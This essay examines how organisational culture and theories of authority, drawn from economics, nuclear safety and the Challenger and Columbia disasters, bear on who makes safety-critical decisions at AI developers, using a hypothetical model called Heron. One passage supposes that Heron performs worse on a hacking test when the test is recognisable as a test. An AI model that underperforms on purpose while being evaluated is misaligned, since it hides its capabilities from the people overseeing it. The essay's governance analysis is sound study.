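# How organisational culture shapes who makes safety-critical decisions at AI developers

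## Safety-critical decisions and the meaning of organisational culture

Organisational culture is the set of assumptions, values and habits that members of an organisation share and teach to newcomers. Culture affects who makes safety-critical decisions, and what those people write down, at companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A decision is safety-critical if a mistake in it could cause severe or hard-to-reverse harm. Decisions to start, release, continue or stop a powerful AI system can all be safety-critical.

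The features of an organisation that bear most directly on who makes safety-critical decisions are how it distributes power, how its members cope with uncertainty, and how much influence its founders keep. Researchers developed most of the relevant ideas in economics, management studies and the nuclear industry, so the terms need some adapting before they fit an AI company.

### Six decisions about one model

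A hypothetical company of about a thousand people is planning a new language model called Heron, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text and computer code.

The company must first decide whether to start the training run, which would occupy thousands of specialised chips for months. Its researchers have trained smaller models and extrapolated from them what Heron may be able to do. They have less evidence now than they will have for any later decision, yet this decision affects all the later ones, because a company finds it harder to shelve a model it has already paid for.

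Two months into training, an engineer tests a saved copy of the half-trained model, Heron. It does badly on a test of hacking skill, then much better when she rewords the instructions so that they no longer look like a test. The test may be faulty, or the model may behave differently when it appears to be tested. If she files the result as a software bug, probably no one above her team will hear of it. Her choice of label determines what others will know when they make later go/no-go decisions (whether to proceed), though few people would call her own choice a go/no-go decision.

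When training ends, the company's programmers want Heron to help write its code, which means giving the model access to internal servers. No customer has seen the model and no launch date prompts a review, so a company in this position can start using a model internally without anyone having decided that it should.

Ten days before launch, an outside laboratory needs another two weeks to finish testing whether Heron gives useful help with biological weapons. The product manager asks for a waiver, arguing that the previous model passed the same test. The request may be reasonable, but the product manager's bonus depends on the launch date.

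Release decisions usually follow the most formal process. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive or a designated person makes the final decision with advice from an internal group, according to company rules quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

Three weeks after Heron's release, users find a way around its safeguards, and the company must decide whether to pause the service. A model isn't released until someone approves it, but once released, it keeps running until someone orders a stop. Every hour spent looking for the person who can give that order is another hour in which users can bypass the safeguards.

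Each of these decisions involves five roles: supplying evidence, making a recommendation, deciding, having the power to overrule the decision, and keeping the decision record. The decision record is an account, written before anyone acts, of the evidence, the objections, the decision and who made it. The invented company might fill these roles as follows.

| Decision | Supplies evidence | Recommends | Decides | Can overrule | Keeps the record |
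|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the run | Forecasting team | Head of research | Chief executive | Board | Research office |
| Classify an odd result | Test engineer | Test engineer | Test team leader | Head of safety | Test engineer, in a bug tracker |
| Allow internal use | Test and security teams | Head of engineering | Head of research | Chief executive | Security team |
| Waive a test | Test team | Product manager | Head of safety | Chief executive | Safety committee's secretary |
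| Release | Test team and outside testers | Safety committee | Chief executive | Board | Safety committee's secretary |
| Pause | Monitoring team and users | Safety lead on call | Chief executive | Board | Incident team |

The chief executive makes the decision or can overrule it in five of the six rows. The exception is the odd result, where one engineer supplies the evidence, recommends how to interpret it and writes the only record. Even if a committee and a board review the release decision, they may lack a relevant fact that the company lost months earlier.

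*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) makes a general case for separating such roles. It divides a decision into four steps: initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding decision-makers' performance). Initiation and implementation make up "decision management", while ratification and monitoring make up "decision control". Managers who do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions are more likely to act against the interests of those who do. Fama and Jensen argued that surviving organisations with such managers therefore avoid giving one person exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. By that reasoning, the product manager may ask for the waiver, but someone else should decide whether to grant it.

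Fama and Jensen made an exception for organisations in which one or a few people hold the relevant knowledge, because it is more efficient there for the same people to propose and approve decisions. Most small organisations fit that description, but Fama and Jensen counted research universities as complex even when small, because many people there hold knowledge that is hard to pass on. AI developers resemble universities in this respect. The theory concerns losses to a firm's owners, so it does not account for the harm a bad release can do to people with no stake in the company.

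### Formal and real authority

Delegation means passing the right to decide to another party, which may be a subordinate, a committee, a regulated company, or an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Formal authority is the right to decide under an organisation's rules. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over decisions, and traces the difference to information.

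In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one project or none. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. Each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort. An informed superior picks the project she prefers, while an uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse on her own. So when the superior holds the formal right to decide, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

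In an invented example, a busy chief executive has a 20 per cent chance of working out the right answer to a release question, and the research team has a 90 per cent chance. The team then in effect decides 72 per cent of the time, even though the chief executive always holds the formal right to decide.

The superior's approval makes sense only while the two sides want roughly similar things. The model also makes the reassuring assumption that both sides do nothing in the remaining 8 per cent of cases, in which neither learns anything. A developer that has already announced a launch date may well go ahead anyway.

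### Schein's three levels of culture

An engineer may know the decisive fact and keep it to herself because people in her company do not raise such things. The management scholar Edgar Schein offered a way to study such habits. *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines organisational culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group developed while learning to cope with its problems. The assumptions worked well enough for members to consider them valid, so members teach them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

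*Organizational Culture and Leadership* (Schein, 2010) divides culture into levels by how visible it is. The most visible level consists of artifacts, the practices and products that a visitor can see or hear, such as office layout, forms of address, charters and organisation charts. Artifacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret. Schein gives the example that the Egyptians and the Maya both built pyramids, but Egyptian pyramids were tombs, while Maya pyramids were also temples. A frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and deciding how to respond, is also an artifact.

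The level below artifacts is espoused beliefs and values, the things members say they stand for. These may not match how members behave. Hewlett-Packard officially favoured consensus and teamwork, but engineers in its computer division found they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

The deepest level consists of underlying assumptions, which members take so much for granted that they find any other behaviour inconceivable. If everyone at Heron's developer assumes that problems get fixed after launch, the engineer with the odd test result will see it as a glitch. Another company could have an identical rulebook but staff who assume that surprises are warnings, and there she would treat the result as one. Outsiders can therefore learn only so much from documents. Schein thought it especially dangerous to infer assumptions from artifacts alone, and advised anyone in a hurry to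 talk to insiders.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the agency's review meeting after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. The group left the meaning open until the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), which defines it as the assembly of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority.

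Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a safety consultancy's retrospective on the accident, helps to explain why the inquiries looked beyond individual mistakes. The operators did put the reactor into a dangerously unstable condition. But according to the retrospective, they broke no vital operating principles in doing so, because nobody had set any out. Nobody had told the operating organisation how much depended on one particular safety margin either, or how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. If that is right, the operators had effective control of the reactor but lacked the knowledge they needed to exercise it.

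The IAEA report divides safety culture into the framework that management sets up and how staff respond to it. Managers define and document each person's responsibilities, then check them for gaps and overlaps. Large organisations keep an independent internal unit that monitors safety and reports to senior management. Managers also avoid punishing errors in ways that lead people to hide them. Before a task, staff ask what could go wrong and what other people are responsible for. Good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. The advisory group expected every reader to reply that they already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination.

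*What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, finds no universal definition of the term and lists several competing ones, including "the way we do things around here". For AI developers, a workable definition of safety culture is the part of organisational culture that governs how people notice, report and act on danger.

People also disagree about whether managers can install a safety culture. The IAEA report holds managers responsible for practices that shape attitudes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, warns against treating culture as one more component to deploy. It describes culture as a "permitting frame" that makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. The two positions differ less than they seem to. A chief executive can announce that any engineer may halt a training run, but the announcement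 does little to determine whether an engineer would dare to do it. That depends on voice, which means speaking up to someone with more power about a problem or a disagreement.

### Power distance, uncertainty avoidance and founder influence

Power distance is the extent to which people with less power accept and expect an unequal distribution of it. The Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede identified it, together with uncertainty avoidance, by comparing answers from IBM employees in dozens of countries. Hofstede (1994) stressed in *The Business of International Business is Culture* that this defines inequality from below, in terms of what subordinates endorse as well as what bosses want.

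Schein gave an example from American managers' experience in some Asian countries. A boss proposes a solution. His subordinate knows it will fail but stays silent to avoid embarrassing him, and may even encourage him if asked. After the failure, the boss asks what the subordinate would have done, and the subordinate cannot answer without embarrassing him. Schein's remedy was to ask subordinates for suggestions and facts before the boss commits to anything. At Heron's developer, that would mean hearing the test engineer before the chief executive states a preference.

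Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by ambiguity and seek rules to reduce it. Hofstede observed that a teacher may say "I don't know" in societies where uncertainty avoidance is weak, while students in societies where it is strong expect the teacher to have all the answers.

Founder influence is the effect that founders have on decisions through votes, office, appointments, reputation and the habits they set early. The habits are the least obvious of these. Schein imagined a young business whose sales are falling. Its leader says that the company must advertise more, and at first her colleagues treat this as only her opinion. If advertising keeps working, they gradually forget that anyone doubted it. The belief can then persist after the leader has left.

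The first two terms need caution when applied to a single company. Hofstede regarded organisational cultures as different in kind from national ones, partly because people choose to join and leave organisations. He studied 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands and found six dimensions specific to organisations. Saying that an AI developer has "high power distance" therefore describes how its staff behave towards their superiors, not where the company falls on Hofstede's national scale.

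### Why many rules can accompany large risks

*The 6D model of national culture*, on Hofstede's website, states that uncertainty avoidance has "nothing to do with risk avoidance, nor with following rules". The claim about rules seems to conflict with his own research, which listed an emotional need for rules as typical of workplaces with strong uncertainty avoidance. One of his survey items, reproduced in James Madison University's *Hofstede's Cultural Dimensions*, concerns whether employees should keep to company rules even when they think breaking them would serve the company. The likeliest explanation is that people who fear the unknown want rules to exist because rules are calming, whether or not those rules make anyone safer.

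Suppose that Heron's developer has 200 pages of test procedures, with a threshold for every known hazard. The committee asks whether Heron passed the tests rather than what it might do. Heron passes, the committee feels certain, and the company releases it to millions of people without discussing any hazard that nobody wrote a test for. A company with few rules, whose staff are comfortable admitting that they do not understand the model, might have waited. It might also have released Heron sooner, since tolerance of uncertainty does not guarantee prudence either.

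Evidence is mixed on whether uncertainty avoidance reduces corporate risk-taking. *The conceptual difference really matters* (Alipour, 2019) analysed firms in 44 countries between 1990 and 2017. Higher uncertainty avoidance reduced risk-taking when measured by Hofstede's index, but not when measured by the equivalent index of social practices from GLOBE, another cross-country research programme. Both measures describe countries, and the study covered ordinary business risks, so neither result justifies judging an AI developer's caution by the length of its rulebook.

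### The evidence available

Theory, surveys, cross-country comparisons and research on founders come mostly from other industries. The evidence on AI developers consists largely of published rules, reconstructed decisions, staff testimony, outside assessments, official inquiries and laws. No controlled experiment on AI developers exists. Such an experiment would have to assign different cultures to companies at random and compare their accidents. This is impractical because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, none is likely to let a researcher change its chain of command, and the accidents that matter most are too rare to compare.

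## What organisational theory predicts about who decides

Nobody can rerun Heron's release in a differently organised company to see who would decide. Theories based on other organisations offer predictions, some of which contradict each other.

### The pyramid, the machine, the market and the family

Owen James Stevens, a professor at the business school INSEAD, gave separate groups of French, West German and British management students the same description of a conflict between two departments. He asked them what was wrong and how to resolve the conflict. Most of the French students referred the problem to the next level of authority. The Germans suggested rules to settle such problems in future. The British wanted the two department heads to communicate better, perhaps after training in human relations.

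Stevens concluded that each group had a different model of an organisation in mind. Hofstede's *The Cultural Relativity of Organizational Practices and Theories* (1983) related these models to power distance and uncertainty avoidance. The French model was a pyramid held together by a chain of command and rules, with large power distance and strong uncertainty avoidance. The German model was a well-oiled machine, with strong uncertainty avoidance but smaller power distance. Its rules settle everything, so bosses rarely need to give orders. The British model was a village market, with small power distance and weak uncertainty avoidance, where people resolve problems by negotiating. No student group matched the remaining combination, large power distance with weak uncertainty avoidance. After a discussion with an Indian colleague, Hofstede described it as a family, where a father-like leader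 has undisputed authority but there are few formal rules.

The table below applies the scheme to Heron's release. Its entries are deductions from the theory, and they are not findings about AI companies.

| Model | Who decides on the release | What the record contains | Where a warning could get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | The chief executive, after each level below has approved | A signature from every level | At a level that softens it before passing it up |
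| Well-oiled machine | No one in particular: the model goes out if its scores meet the written thresholds | Scores, thresholds and exceptions | Among hazards that have no test |
| Village market | The research, safety and product leads, by negotiation | Scattered messages and the agreed outcome | In a compromise that nobody wrote down |
| Family | The leader, often a founder, in person | Perhaps only the announcement | With staff who do not want to disappoint the leader |

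A machine-like developer, like the one with 200 pages of test procedures, has no threshold for a new hazard. Hofstede observed that when a subject is too fuzzy for laws, people can feel more secure by appointing experts and accepting their word as a kind of law. The developer might therefore appoint a biosecurity specialist and treat her judgement as if it were a test score. That would be risky if she had doubts, since people in this position turn to an expert because they assume she has none.

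The scheme also suggests that a chief executive cannot change who decides just by inviting people to take part. Hofstede contrasted workplaces where subordinates expect their boss to consult them with workplaces where they expect to be told what to do. In the second kind, subordinates may raise no objections even when asked. American "participative leadership" falls between the two, with subordinates contributing to a decision that the leader still makes. By Hofstede's account, subordinates in Denmark, Sweden or Israel may contribute without being invited.

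The scheme may not be a reliable guide to safety-critical decisions, because it started from a single classroom exercise about a quarrel between departments that put no one in danger, and one of its four models came from a conversation. It is also least informative about the country where many leading AI developers are based. The United States scored 40 for power distance and 46 for uncertainty avoidance, on scales that run from about 0 to 100. Hofstede put it close to the centre of his diagram and thought that all four models existed there, with none dominant.

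Hofstede's warning against treating organisational cultures like national ones applies here too. In BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture*, he wrote that countries differ mostly in values, which people acquire as children, while organisations differ mostly in practices, which people learn at work and can unlearn. One dimension he found among Danish and Dutch organisations, tight versus loose control, describes how formal and punctual an organisation is, which bears directly on record-keeping. He expected tight control in banks and pharmaceutical companies and loose control in research laboratories, and he found that loose control went with recent growth and highly educated staff. An AI developer resembles a research laboratory in all these respects, even if its product needs the kind of paperwork a drug company produces.

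The four models therefore work best as descriptions of habits that any company might have. A single developer could run its test team like a machine and its executive team like a family.

### When a chief executive gains by giving up a decision

Hofstede's scheme starts from what people expect of authority, whereas Aghion and Tirole asked when a superior who cares only about results would delegate a decision. At an AI developer, the superior is the chief executive, informed as before with probability *E*, and the subordinate is the safety team, informed with probability *e*.

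The chief executive gets a benefit *B* from the option she likes best. The safety team may prefer another option. If the team gets its favourite, her expected benefit is α*B*, where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that both prefer the same option.

If she keeps formal authority, her expected payoff before subtracting the cost of her own effort is:

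*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

The first term covers the cases in which she picks her own favourite, and the second those in which she approves the team's. If she delegates formal authority, her payoff becomes:

*e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*

Now an informed team picks its own favourite. Her preference prevails only when the team knows nothing and she does.

Suppose that *B* is 100, *E* is 0.3 and α is 0.6. The safety team's probability of being informed is 0.8 if she keeps authority and 0.95 if she delegates, because the team works harder when nobody can overrule its findings. This extra effort is the main benefit of delegation in the model. Keeping authority gives her 30 + (0.7 × 0.8 × 60), or 63.6. Delegating gives her (0.95 × 60) + (0.05 × 30), or 58.5. The table also gives results for closer agreement, and for a team that works no harder after delegation.

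| The chief executive's choice | Payoff if α = 0.6 | Payoff if α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep authority (*e* = 0.8) | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| Delegate, and the team works no harder (*e* = 0.8) | 54.0 | 78.0 |
| Delegate, and the team works harder (*e* = 0.95) | 58.5 | 87.0 |

She should keep the decision when α is 0.6 and delegate it when α is 0.9. The balance tips at about 0.73.

If the team works no harder, delegation leaves her worse off at both levels of agreement. Who holds formal authority changes the outcome only when both sides are informed, which here happens in 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, of cases. In those cases, delegation replaces her favourite with the team's. She therefore delegates only if the team's extra effort is worth more to her than this loss.

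Even if the superior keeps formal authority, the safety team effectively decides in 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of cases, which an organisation chart would not show. Overload and urgency both raise this percentage. A superior with many subordinates has less time to study each proposal, and Aghion and Tirole showed that some overload can benefit a firm because it makes her promise not to interfere believable. If a product will soon be obsolete, she investigates a proposal briefly or not at all before approving it. A chief executive who expects a rival's model next month is in much the same position.

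Performance pay also transfers real authority downwards. It gives subordinates a reason to find good projects and recommend what their superior wants, so she checks their recommendations less. This works only as well as the measure used to set the bonus. Heron's product manager earns his bonus for meeting a launch date, which brings his interests closer to his superior's if she wants speed but does nothing to protect people the model might harm.

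A less familiar implication of the model is that a safety team without formal authority may have reason not to write down what it knows. Suppose the team has an early clue that would make the chief executive's own investigation easier. Learning more may help her choose well, but it may also lead her to overrule the team. The closer the team's interests are to hers, the larger the share of the benefit it can expect from her favourite option. The team gains from telling her only if this share exceeds *e*, its own chance of being informed. If *e* is 0.8, a team with an expected share below 0.8 does better by keeping quiet. A team with formal authority doesn't have this reason to keep quiet, because she can't overrule it. The result can reverse if the two sides largely agree and passing on information takes work, since a well-informed team that can decide for itself may not bother to share what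 it knows.

Aghion and Tirole also described an intermediate arrangement, contingent delegation, in which the subordinate starts a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at a cost. She therefore steps in only when the stakes are high. A company that releases Heron and keeps the right to pause it has a similar arrangement. Aghion and Tirole's model includes the cost of reversing course, but not the harm that users could do with Heron in the meantime.

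The model's greatest weakness for safety-critical decisions is that α measures only how closely the team's interests match the chief executive's, and leaves out the public's. A safety team that cares more about the public than the chief executive does has a lower α, and in the model this is a reason to deny it authority. The result could be different if the superior were a board whose members cared more about the public than she does. Aghion and Tirole listed a board and its management among the pairs the model describes.

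### Deference to expertise, and the case against relying on it

In the model, real authority moves down because superiors lack time or knowledge. Researchers studying high-reliability organisations (HROs), which run hazardous operations with fewer serious accidents than expected, found that some organisations move this authority down deliberately. The research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. Karlene Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the original group was Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and herself, and that Karl Weick soon joined them.

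Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned the findings into advice for managers. *High reliability organizations* (2019) condenses this advice into five maxims, which tell managers to notice weak signals, avoid extreme simplification, watch operations closely, stay committed to resilience and defer to expertise. The first maxim requires some pessimism. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes people who "worry chronically" that errors are already present in their work, and who find it hard to sustain that worry.

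Deferring to expertise means letting whoever knows most about a problem make the decision, whatever their rank. Aircraft carriers are the classic example. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend flight operations without first asking a superior, and had a duty to do so in the right circumstances. The navy's members followed the hierarchy in routine matters, deferred to expertise under pressure, and returned to the hierarchy afterwards.

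At Heron's developer, the expert on the odd hacking result is the engineer who produced it. Under deference to expertise, nobody could proceed until she, or someone who understood the result equally well, had explained it. The head of safety would not receive the same deference because of job title alone.

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that such habits could prevent the worst accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he described two properties of dangerous systems. Interactive complexity means small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means one step follows another so quickly or rigidly that people have no time to intervene. Perrow thought serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in systems with both properties, however good the staff.

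He also saw a contradiction in how to run such a system. Because it is complex, people on the spot need the freedom to investigate and improvise, but because it is tightly coupled, it also needs central control and immediate obedience, and an organisation cannot fully provide both.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the optimistic view against the safety record of American nuclear weapons. He found that the apparently excellent record included a series of close calls, and that some safeguards had created new dangers. The US Air Force kept an armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that the crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed near the base. If its weapons had detonated, the accident could have been mistaken for an attack. Sagan also argued that strong loyalty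 inside an organisation can lead members to hide mistakes, so the discipline that HRO researchers admired may stop the organisation from learning.

Defenders of HRO research answered the two critics in different ways. La Porte and Paula Consolini conceded part of Perrow's case in a 1991 paper. According to Psych Safety's guide to that paper, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, accidents remain normal in Perrow's sense. Researchers can study how some organisations keep accidents rare without claiming that they can be eliminated. Weick replied to the supposed contradiction by arguing that culture can take the place of central control, because people who share the same assumptions about what matters can act separately but consistently. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* describes his later work with Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld as an account of what people do from moment to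 moment, whereas Perrow had treated a system's structure as given.

Both sides are hard to prove wrong. Perrow's supporters can say that a safe plant just hasn't had its accident yet, and HRO supporters can say that a plant that had an accident was never highly reliable. Evidence about carriers also transfers poorly to AI developers. A carrier crew lands aircraft day after day and quickly sees the results, while a developer releases a flagship model only occasionally, and each one may behave in ways the last did not.

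Perrow's two properties still help to distinguish Heron's decisions during training from those after release. He classed research and development firms as complex but loosely coupled, and training fits that description reasonably well. The company can halt the run for a week while the engineer investigates, at some expense but without danger. After release, customers may connect Heron to thousands of AI agents that act within seconds. By Perrow's reasoning, the engineer's judgement should carry the most weight during training, while a stop after release needs someone who can order it immediately.

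### How NASA came to accept damage to the Challenger's seals

On 27 January 1986, the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, rank prevailed over expertise, unlike on the flight deck. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but cold weather had stiffened them.

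In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the disaster to a process she called the normalisation of deviance. People see something unexpected, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal. The deviance is often a departure from a design or a standard, and those involved may be following every procedure.

The process took years. The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When the shuttle returned from its second flight, in November 1981, one ring was eroded. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center studied the damage. They concluded that a ring could survive worse erosion and that a second ring backed it up. They formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again.

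Vaughan found that the same sequence recurred: a sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, managers accepted the risk, and the next launch went ahead. Each successful launch seemed to confirm the decision to accept the risk. People compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original expectation of no damage.

The exceptions grew. In January 1985 a launch in cold weather let more gas past the seals than any before it, and some Thiokol engineers began to suspect that the cold was a cause. Later that year NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for one flight after another.

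On the afternoon before the launch, Mulloy told the mission's management team that the boosters presented no constraints. His testimony to the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, shows that this assessment covered the temperatures of the recovery batteries and a fuel module, but not the seals. His staff expected the batteries and the module to stay above their low-temperature limits.

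That evening Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA officials challenged the data. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that gas had also leaked past the rings on a launch at 75°F (24°C), which seemed to undermine the link with cold. Thiokol asked for a short break to confer in private.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, described the break in an account published by the Online Ethics Center. He and his colleague Arnie Thompson argued their case but gave up when the managers met them with cold stares. Jerry Mason, a senior executive, then asked if he was the only one who wanted to fly. He told Bob Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the advice without seeking the engineers' agreement, and the NASA staff on the call did not know how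 the managers had reached the new position.

The dispute never reached the officials who made the final launch decision. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that they did not know about the recent problems with the rings, Thiokol's original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission judged that they would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had formal authority and approved what better-informed subordinates proposed. The model does not explain why the best-informed people lost the argument inside Thiokol. This may be partly because they had what economists call soft information, which others cannot readily verify. Engineers who were uneasy about cold rubber found it hard to defend their concern when a manager asked for proof.

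It is less clear whether better data would have saved the crew. Aerossurance cites the statistician Edward Tufte's view that showing all the data on how the rings had performed would probably have changed the decision, but adds that nobody may have collected that data in one place.

Vaughan and the commission also explained the managers' behaviour differently. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, the official verdict was that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell senior officials or act promptly. Vaughan thought it misleading to say that the managers knowingly gambled with lives. In her account, they had followed NASA's procedures and, through them, come to see the joint as an acceptable risk. The two accounts overlap, since the Rogers Commission called one chapter of its report "An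 Accident Rooted in History", but they suggest different remedies. A company needs better reporting to the top if its managers withhold a known danger. That may not be enough if everyone has learned to see the danger as normal, because even a fully informed chief executive might read the same reassuring history and approve the launch.

### What the Columbia board found in 2003

NASA changed its managers, its boosters and its safety organisation after Challenger. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

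The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose report appeared that August, saw a close parallel with Challenger. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow foam to strike it, but foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights for which the board had pictures, and the shuttle had returned safely each time. Managers gradually reclassified the strikes from a danger to a maintenance problem. NASA had kept flying even after a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster a few months before the Columbia accident.

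During Columbia's flight, engineers worried about the wing tried to get pictures of it from military satellites or telescopes, but managers did not pursue the requests. The board noted that engineers are usually required to prove that the shuttle is safe, but these engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. They could not do that without the pictures. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal 17 years earlier.

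The board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan advised the board, so its report is not an entirely independent test of her theory. But most of the managers had changed between the two accidents, which makes it harder to blame either one on a few individuals. The board recommended a technical authority, independent of the shuttle programme's budget and schedule, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and decide on any waivers.

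### Central control or local expertise

These theories conflict on who at a developer should make a decision such as Heron's release. In Aghion and Tirole's model, superiors should keep decisions that matter greatly to them, especially if they cannot count on subordinates to share their aims. HRO researchers would let the decision move to whoever understands the danger. The conflict is sharpest for a release because it is both highly important and highly technical.

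Separating the power to stop from the power to start resolves part of the disagreement. A sailor on the flight deck can halt operations but cannot order a launch. Similarly, a developer could leave the release decision with the chief executive but let the head of any test team block it. Engineers would have more reason to investigate because their findings would be harder to dismiss, and a mistaken objection would usually only delay the release.

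Thiokol, however, already had something close to a veto. NASA officials wanted the company's written approval before launch, and Thiokol's managers gave it against their own engineers' advice. The managers who held the right to object answered to NASA, an important customer. An AI developer that gives its head of safety a veto has to ask who could persuade that person to decide as a manager rather than as a safety expert.

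Vaughan's work points to another problem with deferring to experts, which is that they can get used to a danger because they see it every day. The engineers who opposed the launch and their managers had both accepted damaged seals on earlier flights. Someone from outside the team may spot a departure from the original standard more easily, even with less technical knowledge. The Columbia board's proposal for an independent authority is based on that idea.

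### Written rules or judgement

Challenger supports both sides of the argument about rules. On the morning of the launch, an inspection crew found unusually low temperatures on the boosters. Charles Stevenson, who led the crew, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had not reported them because no launch criterion required it. A company that resembles the well-oiled machine is vulnerable to this kind of failure, which one more rule would have prevented. But NASA did have a formal constraint concerning the joint, and it was ineffective because Mulloy, whom it was meant to restrain, could waive it and repeatedly did.

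Leaving more to judgement would not clearly have helped. William Rogers, the commission's chairman, complained that witnesses had described people who voted "maybe" or did not vote at all. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported in February 1986 that he said the process should "require people to take stands and you should have a record of it". In a village market, people may settle a release by talking until the objections stop, but people can stop objecting without changing their minds, as Boisjoly did.

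A record of each person's position would have preserved the engineers' dissent. It would have helped less with the gradual change in what NASA accepted, because each step was already documented, with reasons and signatures. To show that change, a decision record also has to include the original standard. When Heron's product manager asks to skip the last two weeks of biological testing, the safety committee could read his request beside the original requirement and every earlier waiver. Its members would then see how far they had moved from what they once thought safe, but they would still have to judge whether this waiver went too far.

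## What surveys and cross-country studies find about hierarchy and uncertainty

Hofstede's four models of organisation (pyramid, machine, market and family) began with an exercise in which students suggested how to settle a hypothetical office dispute. Other researchers have compared cultures using records of mountaineering expeditions and plane crashes, and surveys of people who do dangerous work. Most of them measured culture by country, so their results describe nations better than individual companies.

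### Hierarchy on Himalayan expeditions

A climbing team near a summit must decide whether to continue or turn back. In 2015 the management researchers Eric Anicich, Roderick Swaab and Adam Galinsky used such teams to study whether hierarchy helps or harms a group in danger. In their experiment, expert climbers from 27 countries expected a team with a hierarchical culture to coordinate better than an egalitarian one. They also expected its members to share less information and to have less psychological safety, the sense that a person can speak up without suffering for it.

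The experiment recorded only what climbers expected, so the researchers also analysed 5,104 real Himalayan expeditions by 30,625 climbers from 56 countries. The records run from 1905 to 2012, according to the German broadcaster DW. Expeditions from more hierarchical countries got more climbers to the summit, but more of their climbers died on the way. DW suggests that hierarchical teams act with more determination because they spend less time on discussion, but that their junior members may keep their doubts to themselves.

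Climbers from hierarchical countries might take more risks, which would also produce more summits and more deaths. INSEAD reports that the researchers adjusted for risk preferences, conditions on the mountain, and features of each expedition and country. They also looked at solo climbers and found that the pattern appeared only in groups. If a taste for risk explained the pattern, it should also have appeared among solo climbers, who have nobody to obey or warn. This comparison is the best reason to think that hierarchy itself mattered, but it does not settle the question, because people who climb in the Himalayas alone are unusual, and if there are few of them, a real effect among them would be hard to detect.

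The benefits of hierarchy may also be easier to notice than its harms. If Heron's developer becomes more hierarchical and starts launching its models on time, everyone sees the improvement within months. But if the hierarchy also keeps someone from giving a warning, that may take years to come to light.

### Rank and safety culture in air traffic control

In *Safety culture and power*, Tear, Reader and colleagues (2020) analysed a survey of 13,573 staff at 21 national air traffic providers, including controllers, engineers, administrators and managers. Managers rated their organisation's safety culture more highly than frontline staff did. Staff in countries with high power distance gave lower ratings, and the gap between managers' ratings and those of controllers and administrators was wider in these countries.

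To illustrate this last result with invented numbers, suppose that managers and controllers rate their organisation from 1 to 5. In an egalitarian country, managers give it 4.2 and controllers give it 4.0. In a hierarchical country, managers give it 4.0 and controllers give it 3.3. Both groups give lower ratings in the hierarchical country, and the gap between them is also wider, at 0.7 instead of 0.2. An executive there who relies on her own impression of safety would be further from her staff's view, and her staff would be less likely to correct her.

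The gap does not prove that the controllers are right, because managers may know of repairs and investigations that controllers never hear about. Still, a company that asks only its managers about safety culture can expect a more favourable answer than its frontline staff would give.

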